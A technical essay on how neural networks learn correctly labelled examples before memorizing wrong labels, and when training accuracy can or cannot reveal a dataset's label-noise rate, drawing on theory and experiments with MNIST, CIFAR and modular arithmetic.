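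A small lead for the true label over each wrong label can be sufficient if there are enough examples. At *r* = 0.8, the MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes still predicted the true class for most of the wrongly labelled images at epoch 5. MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, so about 1,200 had the true label and about 530 had each wrong one. With only ten images of a digit, the expected numbers would be two and 0.9, and some wrong label would often be at least as common as the true one by chance.

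### Clean-priority learning

The count assumes that photographs of the same class have nearly identical gradients. In *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) examined when this assumption is reasonable and what follows from it. They call the memorization effect clean-priority learning. For a two-class problem, the gradient of one example is the difference between the predicted probability and the label, multiplied by the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights. This derivative doesn't depend on the label. They prove that, for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, similar inputs have similar derivatives at the start of training. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, inputs 30° apart have derivatives about 37° apart, and inputs 90° apart have derivatives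 about 81° apart.

A wrong label reverses the sign of the difference. So while the network still gives both classes a probability of about 0.5, two similar cat images with different labels have almost exactly opposite gradients.

The central assumption is that, for an initial period, the summed gradient of the wrongly labelled examples in each class equals −α times that of the correctly labelled ones, with α below 1. Each training step then has the same direction as it would if every label were correct, but its length is multiplied by (1 − α)/(1 + α). At the start, α is *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of labels that are wrong, so the factor is 1 − 2*r*, which is also the fraction of correct labels minus the fraction of wrong ones. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network initially learns the true classes at a fifth of the speed it would with all labels correct.

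It also follows that, with small enough steps, the loss on correctly labelled examples falls while the loss on wrongly labelled ones rises. On MNIST images of sevens and nines with *r* = 0.4, the error on wrongly labelled images, measured against the observed labels, rose from 50% towards 100%, so *M* fell from 0.5 towards zero.

The proof makes the cancellation argument precise. If the errors fall on cats at random, wrongly and correctly labelled cats have opposite average gradients at the start of training. The proof assumes that this relation persists during training, which Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin motivate by the fact that the derivatives hardly change in very wide networks.

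### Why memorization begins

As the network fits the correct labels, their gradients shrink and those of the wrong labels grow. In the same two-class case, 60 cats are labelled "cat" and 40 are labelled "dog". When the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 on all of them, the correct labels produce a total gradient of size 60 × 0.5 = 30, and the wrong ones produce 40 × 0.5 = 20 in the opposite direction. When the probability reaches 0.6, the totals are 60 × 0.4 and 40 × 0.6, which are both 24. In general, the two gradients cancel when the predicted probability of the true class equals the share of correct labels, 1 − *r*.

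Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin prove that α rises at every step of the initial period if the network is infinitely wide and the learning rate is small enough. On the sevens and nines, the ratio between the two summed gradients fell from about 1.5 to about 1 by the time test accuracy peaked. With more than two classes, they consider only the network's output for the true class, for which the ratio starts at about (*K* − 1)(1 − *r*)/*r*. For ten classes and *r* = 0.4 this is 13.5, which is the ratio of the 54 units of upward pull to the 4 units of downward pull in the count above. The ratio fell steadily during the early phase for convolutional networks (the standard design for images) on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

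If all the cat photographs were identical, training would stop at the balance point. The network would give "cat" a probability of 0.6 and predict it for every photograph, so training accuracy would stay at 1 − *r*. But real photographs differ, and once moving along the shared direction no longer lowers the loss, the remaining gradient lies along the differences. For example, if one mislabelled cat is sitting on a green sofa, a weight change that responds to the sofa lowers the loss on that photograph while affecting few others.

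By then, wrongly labelled photographs also have larger individual gradients than correctly labelled ones. In the ten-class example with symmetric noise, **p** − **y** has a length of 0.95 for every photograph before training. At the balance point, its length is 0.42 for a correctly labelled cat and 1.14 for a wrongly labelled one. Private directions that were too weak to matter early on now account for most of the remaining possible reduction in training loss.

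### A linear classifier has both phases

The two phases do not require a deep network. Liu and colleagues, who observed them on CIFAR-10 in 2020, also proved that they occur in a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The data in their proof come from two round clouds of points, centred at +**v** and −**v**, where **v** has length 1, with a fixed, small spread σ in every direction. Each label is wrong at random with probability *r*. There are *n* examples with *d* input numbers each, where *n* and *d* are both very large and *d*/*n* lies between 1 − *r* and 1. For 1,000 examples and *r* = 0.2, *d* would be between 800 and 1,000.

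Under these conditions, the classifier performs at about chance level at first, so it assigns the true class to at most 50.01% of the wrongly labelled examples. At some later step it does so for more than 99.99% of them. If training continues indefinitely, it eventually predicts the wrong label for all of them. *M* therefore starts at about 0.5, falls almost to 0 and finally rises to 1.

At first, all predictions are close to 50%, so every example has about the same weight in the gradient. The gradient therefore points roughly along the average of the inputs, each multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its observed label. This average has a component of 1 − 2*r* along **v**, which is large compared with that of a random direction, whose component would be close to zero in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The classifier moves towards **v** and separates the clouds. Liu and colleagues show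 that, by this stage, the weight of the correctly labelled examples in the gradient has fallen and that of the wrongly labelled ones has risen.

Finally, when *d* is greater than (1 − *r*)*n*, there are so many directions unrelated to **v** that some flat boundary almost certainly separates the examples exactly by their observed labels, including the wrong ones. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss eventually finds such a boundary whenever one exists.

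The result shows that the order doesn't depend on layers, convolutions or any other feature of modern networks. But it gives no rate for the final stage, so the classifier's *M* could stay low for a long or a short time.

### Fast and slow directions

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, had reached a similar conclusion for networks with one hidden layer. They prove this by tracking how fast the network can change its predictions in different directions.

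They assume that the inputs form tight, well-separated clusters, each belonging to one class, though a class may have several clusters. Labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label. Gradient descent changes only the first layer of weights. The classes' label values are at least δ apart, and in each cluster at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels are wrong. If the network is wide enough, it predicts the true class of every training example after a limited number of steps, so *a* = 1, *M* = 0 and *A* is exactly 1 − *r*.

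The permitted noise is low. Two classes can use the values −1 and 1, so δ = 2 and up to 25% of the labels may be wrong. Ten classes spaced evenly over the same range have δ = 2/9, which allows only 2.8%. In practice, the effect persists with much more noise. A four-layer network that Li and colleagues trained on MNIST with half the labels corrupted still predicted nearly all the true classes when they stopped training early.

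The proof uses the Jacobian, a table with one row for each training example and one column for each weight. Each entry is how much the prediction on that example changes per small change in that weight. Examples in the same cluster have almost the same row, so a few combinations of weight changes strongly affect the predictions on whole clusters at once, while every other combination has a weak effect. The strength of a combination's effect is its singular value *s*. As long as the Jacobian stays roughly constant, each gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the part of the error which that combination corrects by 1 − η*s*². If a combination's singular value is a tenth as large, correcting its part of the error takes about 100 times as many steps.

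Suppose a cluster has ten examples with the true label +1, but two have the observed label −1, so the average observed label is 0.6. The network can move all ten outputs to 0.6 along a strong direction, and since 0.6 is closer to +1 than to −1, it classifies all ten correctly. To fit the observed labels exactly, it would have to raise eight outputs by 0.4 and lower two by 1.6, and it can separate such nearly identical inputs only along weak directions. Li and colleagues also prove that the weights must move a distance at least proportional to the gap between the labels divided by the distance between the inputs, so a wrong label is harder to fit the more closely its example resembles correctly labelled ones.

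Real images show some of this structure. When a network with about 270,000 weights was applied to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The distribution looked much the same before and after training.

### Smooth functions come first

The split into strong and weak directions is closely related to spectral bias, a more general tendency of networks to learn low frequencies before high ones. A function has a low frequency if it changes slowly as the input changes and a high frequency if it fluctuates over short distances. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves. It learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude.

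Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) explain this order for very wide networks in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. They use the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the prediction on another. With it, they split training into independent components, each with its own speed. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the smoother components are easier to learn. On a training set, the speeds are the squared singular values of the Jacobian, so the calculation is essentially the one behind the early-stopping theorem, without the clusters.

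Networks fit random label noise late because it is not smooth. A randomly mislabelled cat among correctly labelled cats is a sharp local jump in the function the network has to fit, and jumps require high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues tested the role of frequency with two classes of MNIST digits, adding a wave to the target values instead of changing labels. With a high-frequency wave, the network fitted the true targets first, and error on clean validation targets dipped before rising again. Strengthening this wave hardly affected the lowest validation error, but a low-frequency wave raised it, because the network fitted that wave early along with the true targets.

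Random label noise contains all frequencies, including low ones. With labels of +1 and −1, the low-frequency part of the noise mainly shifts the local average of the labels. Where the true label is +1, a noise rate of *r* reduces this average from 1 to 1 − 2*r*. The network learns this shift early, which lowers its confidence in the true class but does not change the predicted class unless *r* exceeds 1/2.

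Spectral bias also occurs outside small experiments. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured it in modern image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that improved test accuracy tended to produce functions that were less smooth overall, with higher frequencies, but had lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

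### When the network learns its own features

The results on clean-priority learning and early stopping apply to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, which theorists call lazy training. During lazy training, the network's internal features (the patterns its units respond to) hardly change. Practical networks learn new features, and *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the theory to that case.

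In the simplified data model, each input has two patches. One contains a signal, +**μ** or −**μ** depending on the true class, and the other contains random noise unique to that example. Labels in each class are flipped with a constant probability below one half. The network is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU activations and a fixed second layer. Its weights are their initial values plus a multiple γ of the signal and a separate multiple ρ of each example's noise patch. When an example is correctly labelled, the signal and noise both support the observed label, with a combined strength of about γ + ρ. When the label is wrong, the signal works against it, and the strength is ρ − γ.

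Every training example contributes to γ, the correctly labelled ones positively and the others negatively, while only one example contributes to each ρ. At the start, γ therefore grows relative to ρ in proportion to

$$(1-2r)\; n\,\left(\frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}\right)^{2}$$

where *n* is the number of examples, *d* the number of values in a patch and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The fraction in brackets is the signal-to-noise ratio. If the product is large enough, γ exceeds every ρ at the end of the first stage. The network then assigns all examples to their true class, including every wrongly labelled one, so *A* equals 1 − *r*. The logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is at most ln 2, or 0.69, for correctly labelled examples and at least 0.69 for the others, which is the same statement in terms of the loss, since 0.69 corresponds to a probability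 of one half.

In the second stage, wrongly labelled examples have larger gradients than correctly labelled ones. The growth of γ slows or reverses, while the wrongly labelled examples' ρ keeps growing until it exceeds γ for a constant fraction of them. The proof is by contradiction. If this never happened, the loss on those examples could not approach zero, but it does.

A simulation with 100 examples and 10% wrong labels followed this pattern: accuracy on the wrong labels fell to zero before it rose. VGG, a deeper standard network, also followed the pattern on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars with 20% wrong labels. On the mislabelled images, a method that highlights the pixels behind each prediction marked wings and car outlines at epochs 1 and 41, but marked scattered background pixels at epochs 81 and 121.

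The first stage occurs only if the signal is strong enough. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied a similar model in which *n* times the squared signal-to-noise ratio is small. They prove that ordinary gradient descent then drives the training loss towards zero by fitting the noise patches, and the test error stays above 24% even though every training label is correct. On such data, a network would presumably fit correct and wrong labels at about the same pace. Training accuracy would then rise past 1 − *r* without slowing down, so the curve would not reveal the noise rate. This is most likely to happen with small datasets that have faint signals, such as a few hundred scans of a subtle disease.

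### Assumptions that real data and networks break

Nearly all of these results assume that errors fall at random on the examples of a class. The theorem of Li and colleagues is the exception, since it allows any pattern of errors as long as no cluster has too many. Their condition shows that, in general, the share of correct labels among examples that the network treats as similar is what matters. If the 20 darkest of 100 dogs all have the label "cat", the class as a whole has a margin of 0.6, but the group of dark dogs has a margin of −1. The wrong labels on the dark dogs add up just as correct labels do, and the network can learn them early. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* lists such instance-dependent noise as an open problem.

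The cluster assumption is also stronger than it looks. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object that it requires several correctly labelled examples at practically the same location as each wrongly labelled one, which real datasets often don't have. For example, if a dataset's only photograph of a rare dog breed is mislabelled, there are no correctly labelled examples close enough to counteract the error.

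The theorems cover networks that are linear, have a single hidden layer or are infinitely wide, and the proofs assume that each step of gradient descent uses the whole dataset. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin argue that their result also holds for small batches if most labels in each batch are correct. With *r* = 0.4, about 6% of batches of 50 examples would have mostly wrong labels, compared with 32% of batches of five. But there are exceptions even when training uses the full dataset. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that wrong labels briefly led on MNIST before correct ones overtook them, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the loss initially falls faster on random labels for an arithmetic task.

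The theorems show that under their assumptions *A* passes through a value near 1 − *r*. For anyone estimating *r*, the most serious gap is that none of them predicts at which epoch this happens or how long it lasts for a real network and dataset. They also don't predict how far *a* − *M* falls short of 1. The feature-learning analysis gives the end of the first stage only up to unknown constants, and in terms of quantities, such as the signal strength, that nobody can measure in a real image dataset.

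The peak in accuracy on held-out examples is one practical signal for when to read *A*, but it is uncertain in larger networks. Theories of shallow networks that learn features predict that fitting noise eventually harms test accuracy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of cats and dogs plus 1,400 images of cars with random "cat" or "dog" labels. Test accuracy on cats and dogs eventually declined in small and shallow networks. In large, deep networks, it was highest after the network had fitted every random label, and it hardly declined afterwards. The pattern was similar when randomly labelled cats and dogs replaced the cars, so it is less likely to result from the noise being in a separate class.

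Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reproduce this behaviour exactly in a solvable model with a fixed kernel. One part of the kernel learns the rule that the examples share, and another gives each example some capacity of its own to fit a random label. Depending on the balance between the parts, test error either reaches its minimum partway through training or keeps improving to the end. They leave open how training brings a deep network to a favourable balance. Their result is consistent with correct labels being fitted first, since a network can learn the true classes and later memorize the wrong labels without much increase in test error. But when that happens, *M* is already close to 1 at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so an estimate of *r* from *A* at that epoch would be close to zero.

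## Wrong labels that are learned early

Networks usually fit wrong labels late because those labels have less in common with one another than the correct ones do. Some errors, however, are as regular as correct labels. Suppose a photo archive labels all 100 of its cat photographs "dog" and its other 900 photographs correctly, a noise rate of 0.1. A network trained on this archive learns the easy pattern that cats and dogs share a label. It fits the 100 wrong labels at about the same time as the 900 correct ones, so *A* rises to 1 and the estimated noise rate is zero.

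If the archive renamed every class consistently, calling cats "dog", dogs "truck" and so on, *r* would be 1. But training would go exactly as it would with correct labels, because only the names differ. A method that uses only the archive's images and labels can't detect this. Detecting it requires verified labels or another source that doesn't make the same mistake.

Before it memorizes individual examples, a network can match only those labels that it can predict from the input. As a rough model, suppose it sorts the examples into groups that it treats as similar and predicts the most common observed label in each. Then

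$$1 - A \approx \sum_g w_g\left(1 - \max_j P(\text{observed label}=j \mid g)\right)$$

where *w<sub>g</sub>* is the share of all examples that belong to group *g*. If a fraction *s* of a group's labels are wrong and they all name the same class, the group adds its size times the smaller of *s* and 1 − *s*. Wrong labels in the minority count as errors, as they should. When they are in the majority, the network adopts the wrong label and the remaining correct labels count as errors instead.

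Baygorrea and Gomes trained their MNIST network on a dataset with *r* = 1 in which the errors were only slightly regular. Every image had a label drawn at random from the nine wrong classes, so the labels still contained the information "not a three" for each three. The network learned this, and its final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. When the labels were drawn from all ten classes, test accuracy was 10.1%. Since the best prediction matches one label in nine, the formula gives 1 − *A* as 0.89 early in training. The measured value after one epoch was 0.88, so the curve would have shown that this source was very bad, but not that all its labels were wrong.

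### Errors that follow the image

Errors can be regular even when they affect only part of a class. In *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) studied errors that dominate a subclass, as when most pictures of one dog breed have the label "wolf". They found that networks can memorize such examples quickly early in training, so selecting the labels that a network fits early doesn't remove them. Networks trained for a long time represented the mislabelled examples better, grouping images with similar content into clusters. Their correction method, NoiseCluster, uses these clusters to find and correct the wrong labels. Early epochs are therefore a poor time to look for errors of this type, although they are the best time to count scattered errors.

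Some wrong labels are easy to learn even when they don't dominate a recognizable subclass. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) recorded when a network learned each label in CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise. They counted a label as learned once the network predicted it in two consecutive epochs. They split the 20,000 wrongly labelled images into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest learned, and added each group separately to the 30,000 correctly labelled images. All five resulting datasets had a noise rate of about 12%, but new networks had the lowest test accuracy when trained on the dataset with the earliest-learned errors. A network first trained only on the correct labels also learned this group fastest, so these errors were inherently easy to learn, not just easy in one particular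 run.

The early errors are easy to learn because the images resemble the class they are wrongly assigned to. One image labelled "ship" shows an aeroplane above a large expanse of sea. Yuan and colleagues measured this resemblance using the network's internal features on a dataset with 20% instance-dependent noise. For each wrongly labelled image, they divided its distance in feature space from the centre of the wrong class by its distance from the centre of the true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for errors learned early and 3.92 for the rest. Of the early errors, 53.8% were closer to the wrong class than to the true class, compared with 5.4% of the others.

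At a noise rate of 40%, they also selected the 60% of training labels that a network learned first. If the network had learned all the correct labels before any wrong ones, this selection would contain no errors. The last column is calculated from the one before it.

| Type of noise, *r* = 0.4 | Wrong labels in the selected 60% | Share of all wrong labels that were selected |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 4.57% | 6.9% |
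| Pair-flip | 10.19% | 15.3% |
| Instance-dependent | 12.52% | 18.8% |

Under instance-dependent noise, the usual order still holds for most labels, but nearly a fifth of the wrong ones are among the early labels. If a network matched exactly the selected labels at some epoch, its training accuracy would be 0.6 and the estimate of *r* would be 0.4. That estimate is correct, but only because two errors of equal size would cancel out, as the network would have fitted 19% of the wrong labels and missed 12.5% of the correct ones. On a source with fewer hard images, only the first error would remain and the estimate would be too low.

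Checking the selection again later in training helps only a little. Early Cutting, a method proposed by Yuan and colleagues, looks for early-learned labels that differ from the network's confident predictions at a later epoch. With instance-dependent noise, it removed 300 more images, 91% of them wrongly labelled, which raised test accuracy from 83.1% to 84.3%. The noise rate of the selection fell only from 12.52% to 12.06%, so for most of the wrong labels, the later network still predicted the same label or predicted a different one without much confidence.

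### Human and web errors

Artificial instance-dependent noise may exaggerate or understate how regular real mistakes are. Wei and colleagues made a direct comparison possible by collecting human labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and also generating artificial errors with the same transition matrix *T*. Both versions have the same number of "truck" images labelled "automobile", for example, but in the artificial version those images are chosen at random.

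The team tested whether human errors depend on the image by dividing each CIFAR-10 class into five clusters of similar images and comparing how often each wrong label occurred in each cluster. The clusters of a class had nearly the same mix of labels with artificial noise, but their mixes differed with human noise. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance (*p* = 1.8 × 10<sup>−36</sup>). The next table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-34 after ordinary training on the human labels, and how many points higher it was with artificial noise.

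| Label set | *r* | Test accuracy, human labels | Gain with artificial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9.0% | 87.77% | 4.35 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.02% | 6.01 |
| CIFAR-10, worst label | 40.2% | 77.69% | 9.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.2% | 55.50% | 1.20 |

With correct labels, the network reached 92.92% on CIFAR-10. The majority-vote labels lowered this by 5.15 points, and 4.35 of those points came from which images were mislabelled rather than how many. The gap on CIFAR-100 is much smaller, possibly because *T* already contains some very regular errors there, such as those on streetcars, and artificial noise with the same matrix preserves them.

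The gap also depends on the training method. Human noise was more harmful than artificial noise for most of the methods compared, but not for early-learning regularization, which Liu and colleagues designed to keep a network close to its early predictions. With that method, accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 labels was 1.64 points higher with human noise.

Wei and colleagues also tracked memorization on CIFAR-10 and found that networks memorize more easily with human errors than with artificial ones. They attribute this to people mislabeling ambiguous or misleading images. Their definition of memorization is looser than *M*, since it requires only that the network give some class, possibly the true one, a probability above 0.95. The result supports the view that networks learn human errors sooner, but it doesn't show how far off an estimate of *r* would be.

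Some human labels that count as errors in CIFAR-100 are barely wrong. Many photographs officially labelled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and annotators tended to label them "man". They used this label more than 750 times, although only 500 images officially belong to the class. A network can easily learn to predict "man" from a picture of a man, so these labels would hardly lower *A*.

Researchers have questioned the order of fitting on real errors since at least 2020, when Lu Jiang and colleagues at Google published *Beyond Synthetic Noise*. They gathered images through web searches, had annotators identify the wrongly labelled ones, and mixed these at controlled rates of up to 80% into two standard datasets, one with 50,000 training images in 100 classes and the other with about 8,000 photographs of 196 types of car. They concluded that networks may not learn general patterns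 first when the errors come from the web, at least when the classes are as similar as types of car. A search engine usually returns a wrong image because something about it fits the query, so web errors are often regular for the same reason as the aeroplane above the sea. Wei and colleagues caution that mixing errors in by hand might disturb their natural pattern.

### Pair-flip noise

Pair-flip errors give all mislabeled images of a class the same wrong label, but which images are mislabeled follows no pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how these errors affect *M* on MNIST. The table gives the averages after one epoch, the chance level, and the epoch at which *M* reached 0.1 before and after correction for chance.

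| Noise | *M*, epoch 1 | Chance level | *M* = 0.1 at epoch | Same, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair-flip, *r* = 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| Pair-flip, *r* = 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 8.7 | 9.8 |
| Pair-flip, *r* = 0.3 | 0.044 | 0.036 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Pair-flip, *r* = 0.4 | 0.210 | 0.194 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Symmetric, *r* = 0.4 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

At *r* = 0.4 the network matched 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch, but it had memorized only about 2% of them, after correction for chance. Most of the matches occurred because the network predicted the same wrong class for 19.4% of all images, whether or not their label was wrong. The true label outnumbered the wrong one by only 60 to 40, and the network had not yet settled on the true label for part of each class. Memorization started at epoch 7, compared with epoch 12 under symmetric noise.

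This confusion has surprisingly little effect on the estimate of *r*. Suppose the network predicts the wrong class for a fraction *c* of each class, regardless of the observed labels, and the true class for the rest. Then

$$A = (1-r)(1-c) + rc = 1 - r - c\,(1-2r)$$

With *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.194, *A* is 0.56 and the estimate is 0.44. When the two labels are almost equally common, which one the network predicts hardly affects *A*. The signals for when to read the curve also still worked. Averaged over the four pair-flip rates, test accuracy was 0.9 points below that of the best epoch when Label Wave chose the epoch, 0.7 points below when 1,000 held-out noisy labels were used to choose it, and 18.2 points below after training to the end.

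The estimate fails once the wrong label is in the majority. At *r* = 0.6, *c* would be near 1, *A* would level off near 0.6, and the estimate would be 0.4. A source with 60% pair-flip noise therefore produces the same curve as one with 40%.

### Wrong labels before correct ones

In all the cases so far, the wrong labels learned early are those that the network can predict from the input. On arithmetic tasks, however, a network can fit even randomly drawn wrong labels before correct ones. Liu and Lu trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each wrong label was drawn at random from the 112 wrong answers, and every training step used the whole training set.

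The network's accuracy on the wrong labels rose before its accuracy on the correct ones. This happened with four optimizers (Adam, AdamW, Muon and plain gradient descent), both in networks too small to fit every label and in networks large enough to do so. The lead was modest, and larger when fewer labels were wrong. In the larger networks, training accuracy reached 100% long before test accuracy improved much, a delay known as grokking. These networks therefore memorized each label individually, whether correct or wrong, and only later learned to add.

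*A* then rises past 1 − *r* without levelling off. If *M* is higher than *a*, even the ranking of sources reverses. For example, with *a* = 0.4 and *M* = 0.5, *A* is 0.41 at *r* = 0.1 and 0.43 at *r* = 0.3, so the noisier source looks slightly better.

Liu and Lu explain the lead through gradients. Let **G**<sub>c</sub> and **G**<sub>w</sub> be the summed gradients of the *n*<sub>c</sub> correctly and *n*<sub>w</sub> wrongly labelled examples. For a small step along the total gradient, the loss per example falls in proportion to

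$$s_c = \frac{\mathbf{G}_c\cdot(\mathbf{G}_c+\mathbf{G}_w)}{n_c}, \qquad s_w = \frac{\mathbf{G}_w\cdot(\mathbf{G}_c+\mathbf{G}_w)}{n_w}$$

They found that the two gradients partly opposed each other at the start of training, yet both rates were positive. They argue that each wrongly labelled example gets a stronger push because there are fewer of them. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the product **G**<sub>c</sub>·**G**<sub>w</sub> is negative, and dividing it by the smaller number of wrongly labelled examples reduces *s*<sub>w</sub> more than *s*<sub>c</sub>. For wrong labels to be learned faster, their gradients must also reinforce one another more, per example, than those of correct labels do.

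*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives an advantage of this sort by counting repeated labels. Two sums with the same number in the same position activate similar hidden units, so a training step on one also affects the other, and it helps if their labels agree. Consider 3 + 4 = 7. No other correct sum that starts with 3 or ends with 4 has the answer 7, so none of them helps. If 3 + 4 has the wrong label 9, it gets help from 3 + 6 and from 5 + 4, which are both correctly labelled 9. When all pairs are in the training set, the expected number of such helpers is

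$$2\left(1-\tfrac{1}{113}\right) \text{ for a wrong label}, \qquad 2r\left(1-\tfrac{1}{113}\right) \text{ for a correct one}$$

where *r* is, more exactly, the fraction of labels redrawn at random. At *r* = 0.1 this gives 1.98 helpers for a wrong label and 0.20 for a correct one. The derivation assumes small initial weights and covers only the start of training, but in experiments the loss on random labels did fall faster over the first 100 epochs.

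Two further experiments support the idea that how fast a network fits a label early in training depends on how many similar examples share it. In the first, the correct labels came from addition and the wrong labels from another fixed rule. Under either rule, two sums that share a number never have the same answer, so a similar example with the same label can only come from the other group. The network should therefore fit the smaller group faster. The loss curves showed this, with wrong labels ahead when they made up less than half of the data and behind when they made up more. The second experiment used multiplication with remainders modulo 59, 60 or 61, each for a third of the pairs. All three rules were equally correct, but the loss fell fastest for 60, where answers repeat often (5 × 15 and 13 × 15 both leave 15). The number of similar examples sharing a label also explains why networks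 usually fit correct labels first in photographs.

Sometimes the training accuracy at the end of training is the useful measure instead. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports a run with 10% random labels in which moderate weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, made the network forget the wrong labels but keep the rule. Its training accuracy would then settle near 0.9. With a fifth of that weight decay, the network kept the wrong labels, and with twice as much, it failed to converge, so someone who didn't know *r* could not tell which final accuracy to trust.

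A network can also contain the rule even when its predictions match the wrong labels. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights and recovered near-perfect test accuracy even at *r* = 0.8. Comparing the filtered network's predictions with the observed labels would give a good estimate of *r*. But the filter relies on the periodic structure of modular addition, and their more general method, which keeps or removes whole units, improved test accuracy much less.

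### The reversal on MNIST and the role of batch size

Liu and Lu report a brief lead for wrong labels on MNIST, which would be more worrying for image datasets. They trained a three-layer network on the full dataset at every step, so one epoch was a single step. The last column below is the value of *M* expected by chance, (1 − *a*)/9, if the network is equally accurate on both groups and its mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels.

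| *r* | Epoch | *a* | *M* | Chance level of *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.8% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.8% |

The lead at epoch 1 is almost exactly what chance predicts. After one step the network was wrong about nearly every image, and such a network matches about one in nine randomly chosen wrong labels, so these figures are no evidence that it had fitted any wrong label first. This objection doesn't apply to the arithmetic result, because chance accuracy with 113 possible answers is below 1% and the loss curves show the same order.

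Liu and Lu expect the reversal to weaken or disappear with small batches. When every step uses the full dataset, the same wrong labels contribute each time and their effect accumulates. Small batches contain different wrong labels, and a change that helps fit those in one batch generally doesn't help fit those in the next. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Batch size probably matters less when the steps are very small, because the steps of an epoch then add up to nearly the same change as one step on the full dataset.

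Small batches also make a brief reversal harder to see. With batches of 256, an epoch on MNIST has 235 steps, so a lead that lasted only a few steps would end long before *A* was measured at the end of the first epoch. For most image datasets, regular errors therefore threaten the estimate much more than a reversed order does.

### Which errors the curve can count

The table below applies the rough model from the start of the section to the 1,000 photographs with 200 wrong labels. In every row, *r* is 0.2, and the estimate assumes that the network has learned every regularity and memorized nothing.

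| Where the 200 wrong labels are | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| 20 random photographs per class, spread over the other nine classes | 0.20 |
| 20 random photographs per class, all sent to one other class | 0.20 |
| 20 of the 25 darkest photographs per class, all sent to one other class | 0.05 |
| The 20 darkest photographs per class, all sent to one other class | 0 |
| All photographs of two classes, each class renamed as another | 0 |

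The curve can count errors that a network can't predict from the image, provided the true label remains the most common one among similar examples. A tired annotator who occasionally presses the wrong key makes such errors. The curve can't count errors caused by a misunderstood class definition, a faulty conversion between two coding systems or a misleading background, because these produce the same wrong label for similar inputs. In the third row, the 50 labels counted as errors are the correct labels of the remaining dark photographs, so replacing them with the network's predictions would raise the noise rate to 0.25.

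In this model, regular errors can only lower the estimate, because a group never adds more to it than its actual share of wrong labels. A source with a low estimated noise rate may therefore have few errors, or it may make the same ones consistently. A careful annotator who occasionally slips can get a higher estimated noise rate than one who has systematically misunderstood the task.

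## Separating label noise from difficulty and memorization

Regular errors make a source look cleaner than it is, and correct labels that are hard for the network to learn make it look noisier. Training accuracy alone can't show how large either effect is, because *A* depends on three unknowns, *a*, *M* and *r*. Suppose a network trained on 1,000 skin photographs in ten classes has a training accuracy of 0.72, so its predictions differ from 280 observed labels. Every row of this table is consistent with that accuracy.

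| *a* | *M* | *r* | The 280 mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 280 correct labels |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 180 correct labels, 100 wrong ones |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.20 | 80 correct labels, 200 wrong ones |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.28 | 280 wrong labels |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 280 wrong labels (the network has memorized another 120) |

While *M* is zero, 1 − *A* is an upper limit on *r*. A more precise estimate of *r* requires separate information about *a*, and about *M* if it may have started to rise.

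### Why networks miss correct labels

The number of classes matters when interpreting training accuracy. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, and some of its classes are similar, such as its five kinds of tree. A small data source has a similar problem even with few classes, because it has fewer similar examples whose gradients add up.

Poor inputs also delay learning. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) added random pixel noise to some ImageNet photographs without changing their labels. The network learned these photographs later than the unaltered ones. A clinic whose old camera takes noisy images could therefore appear to have careless annotators even if its labels are correct.

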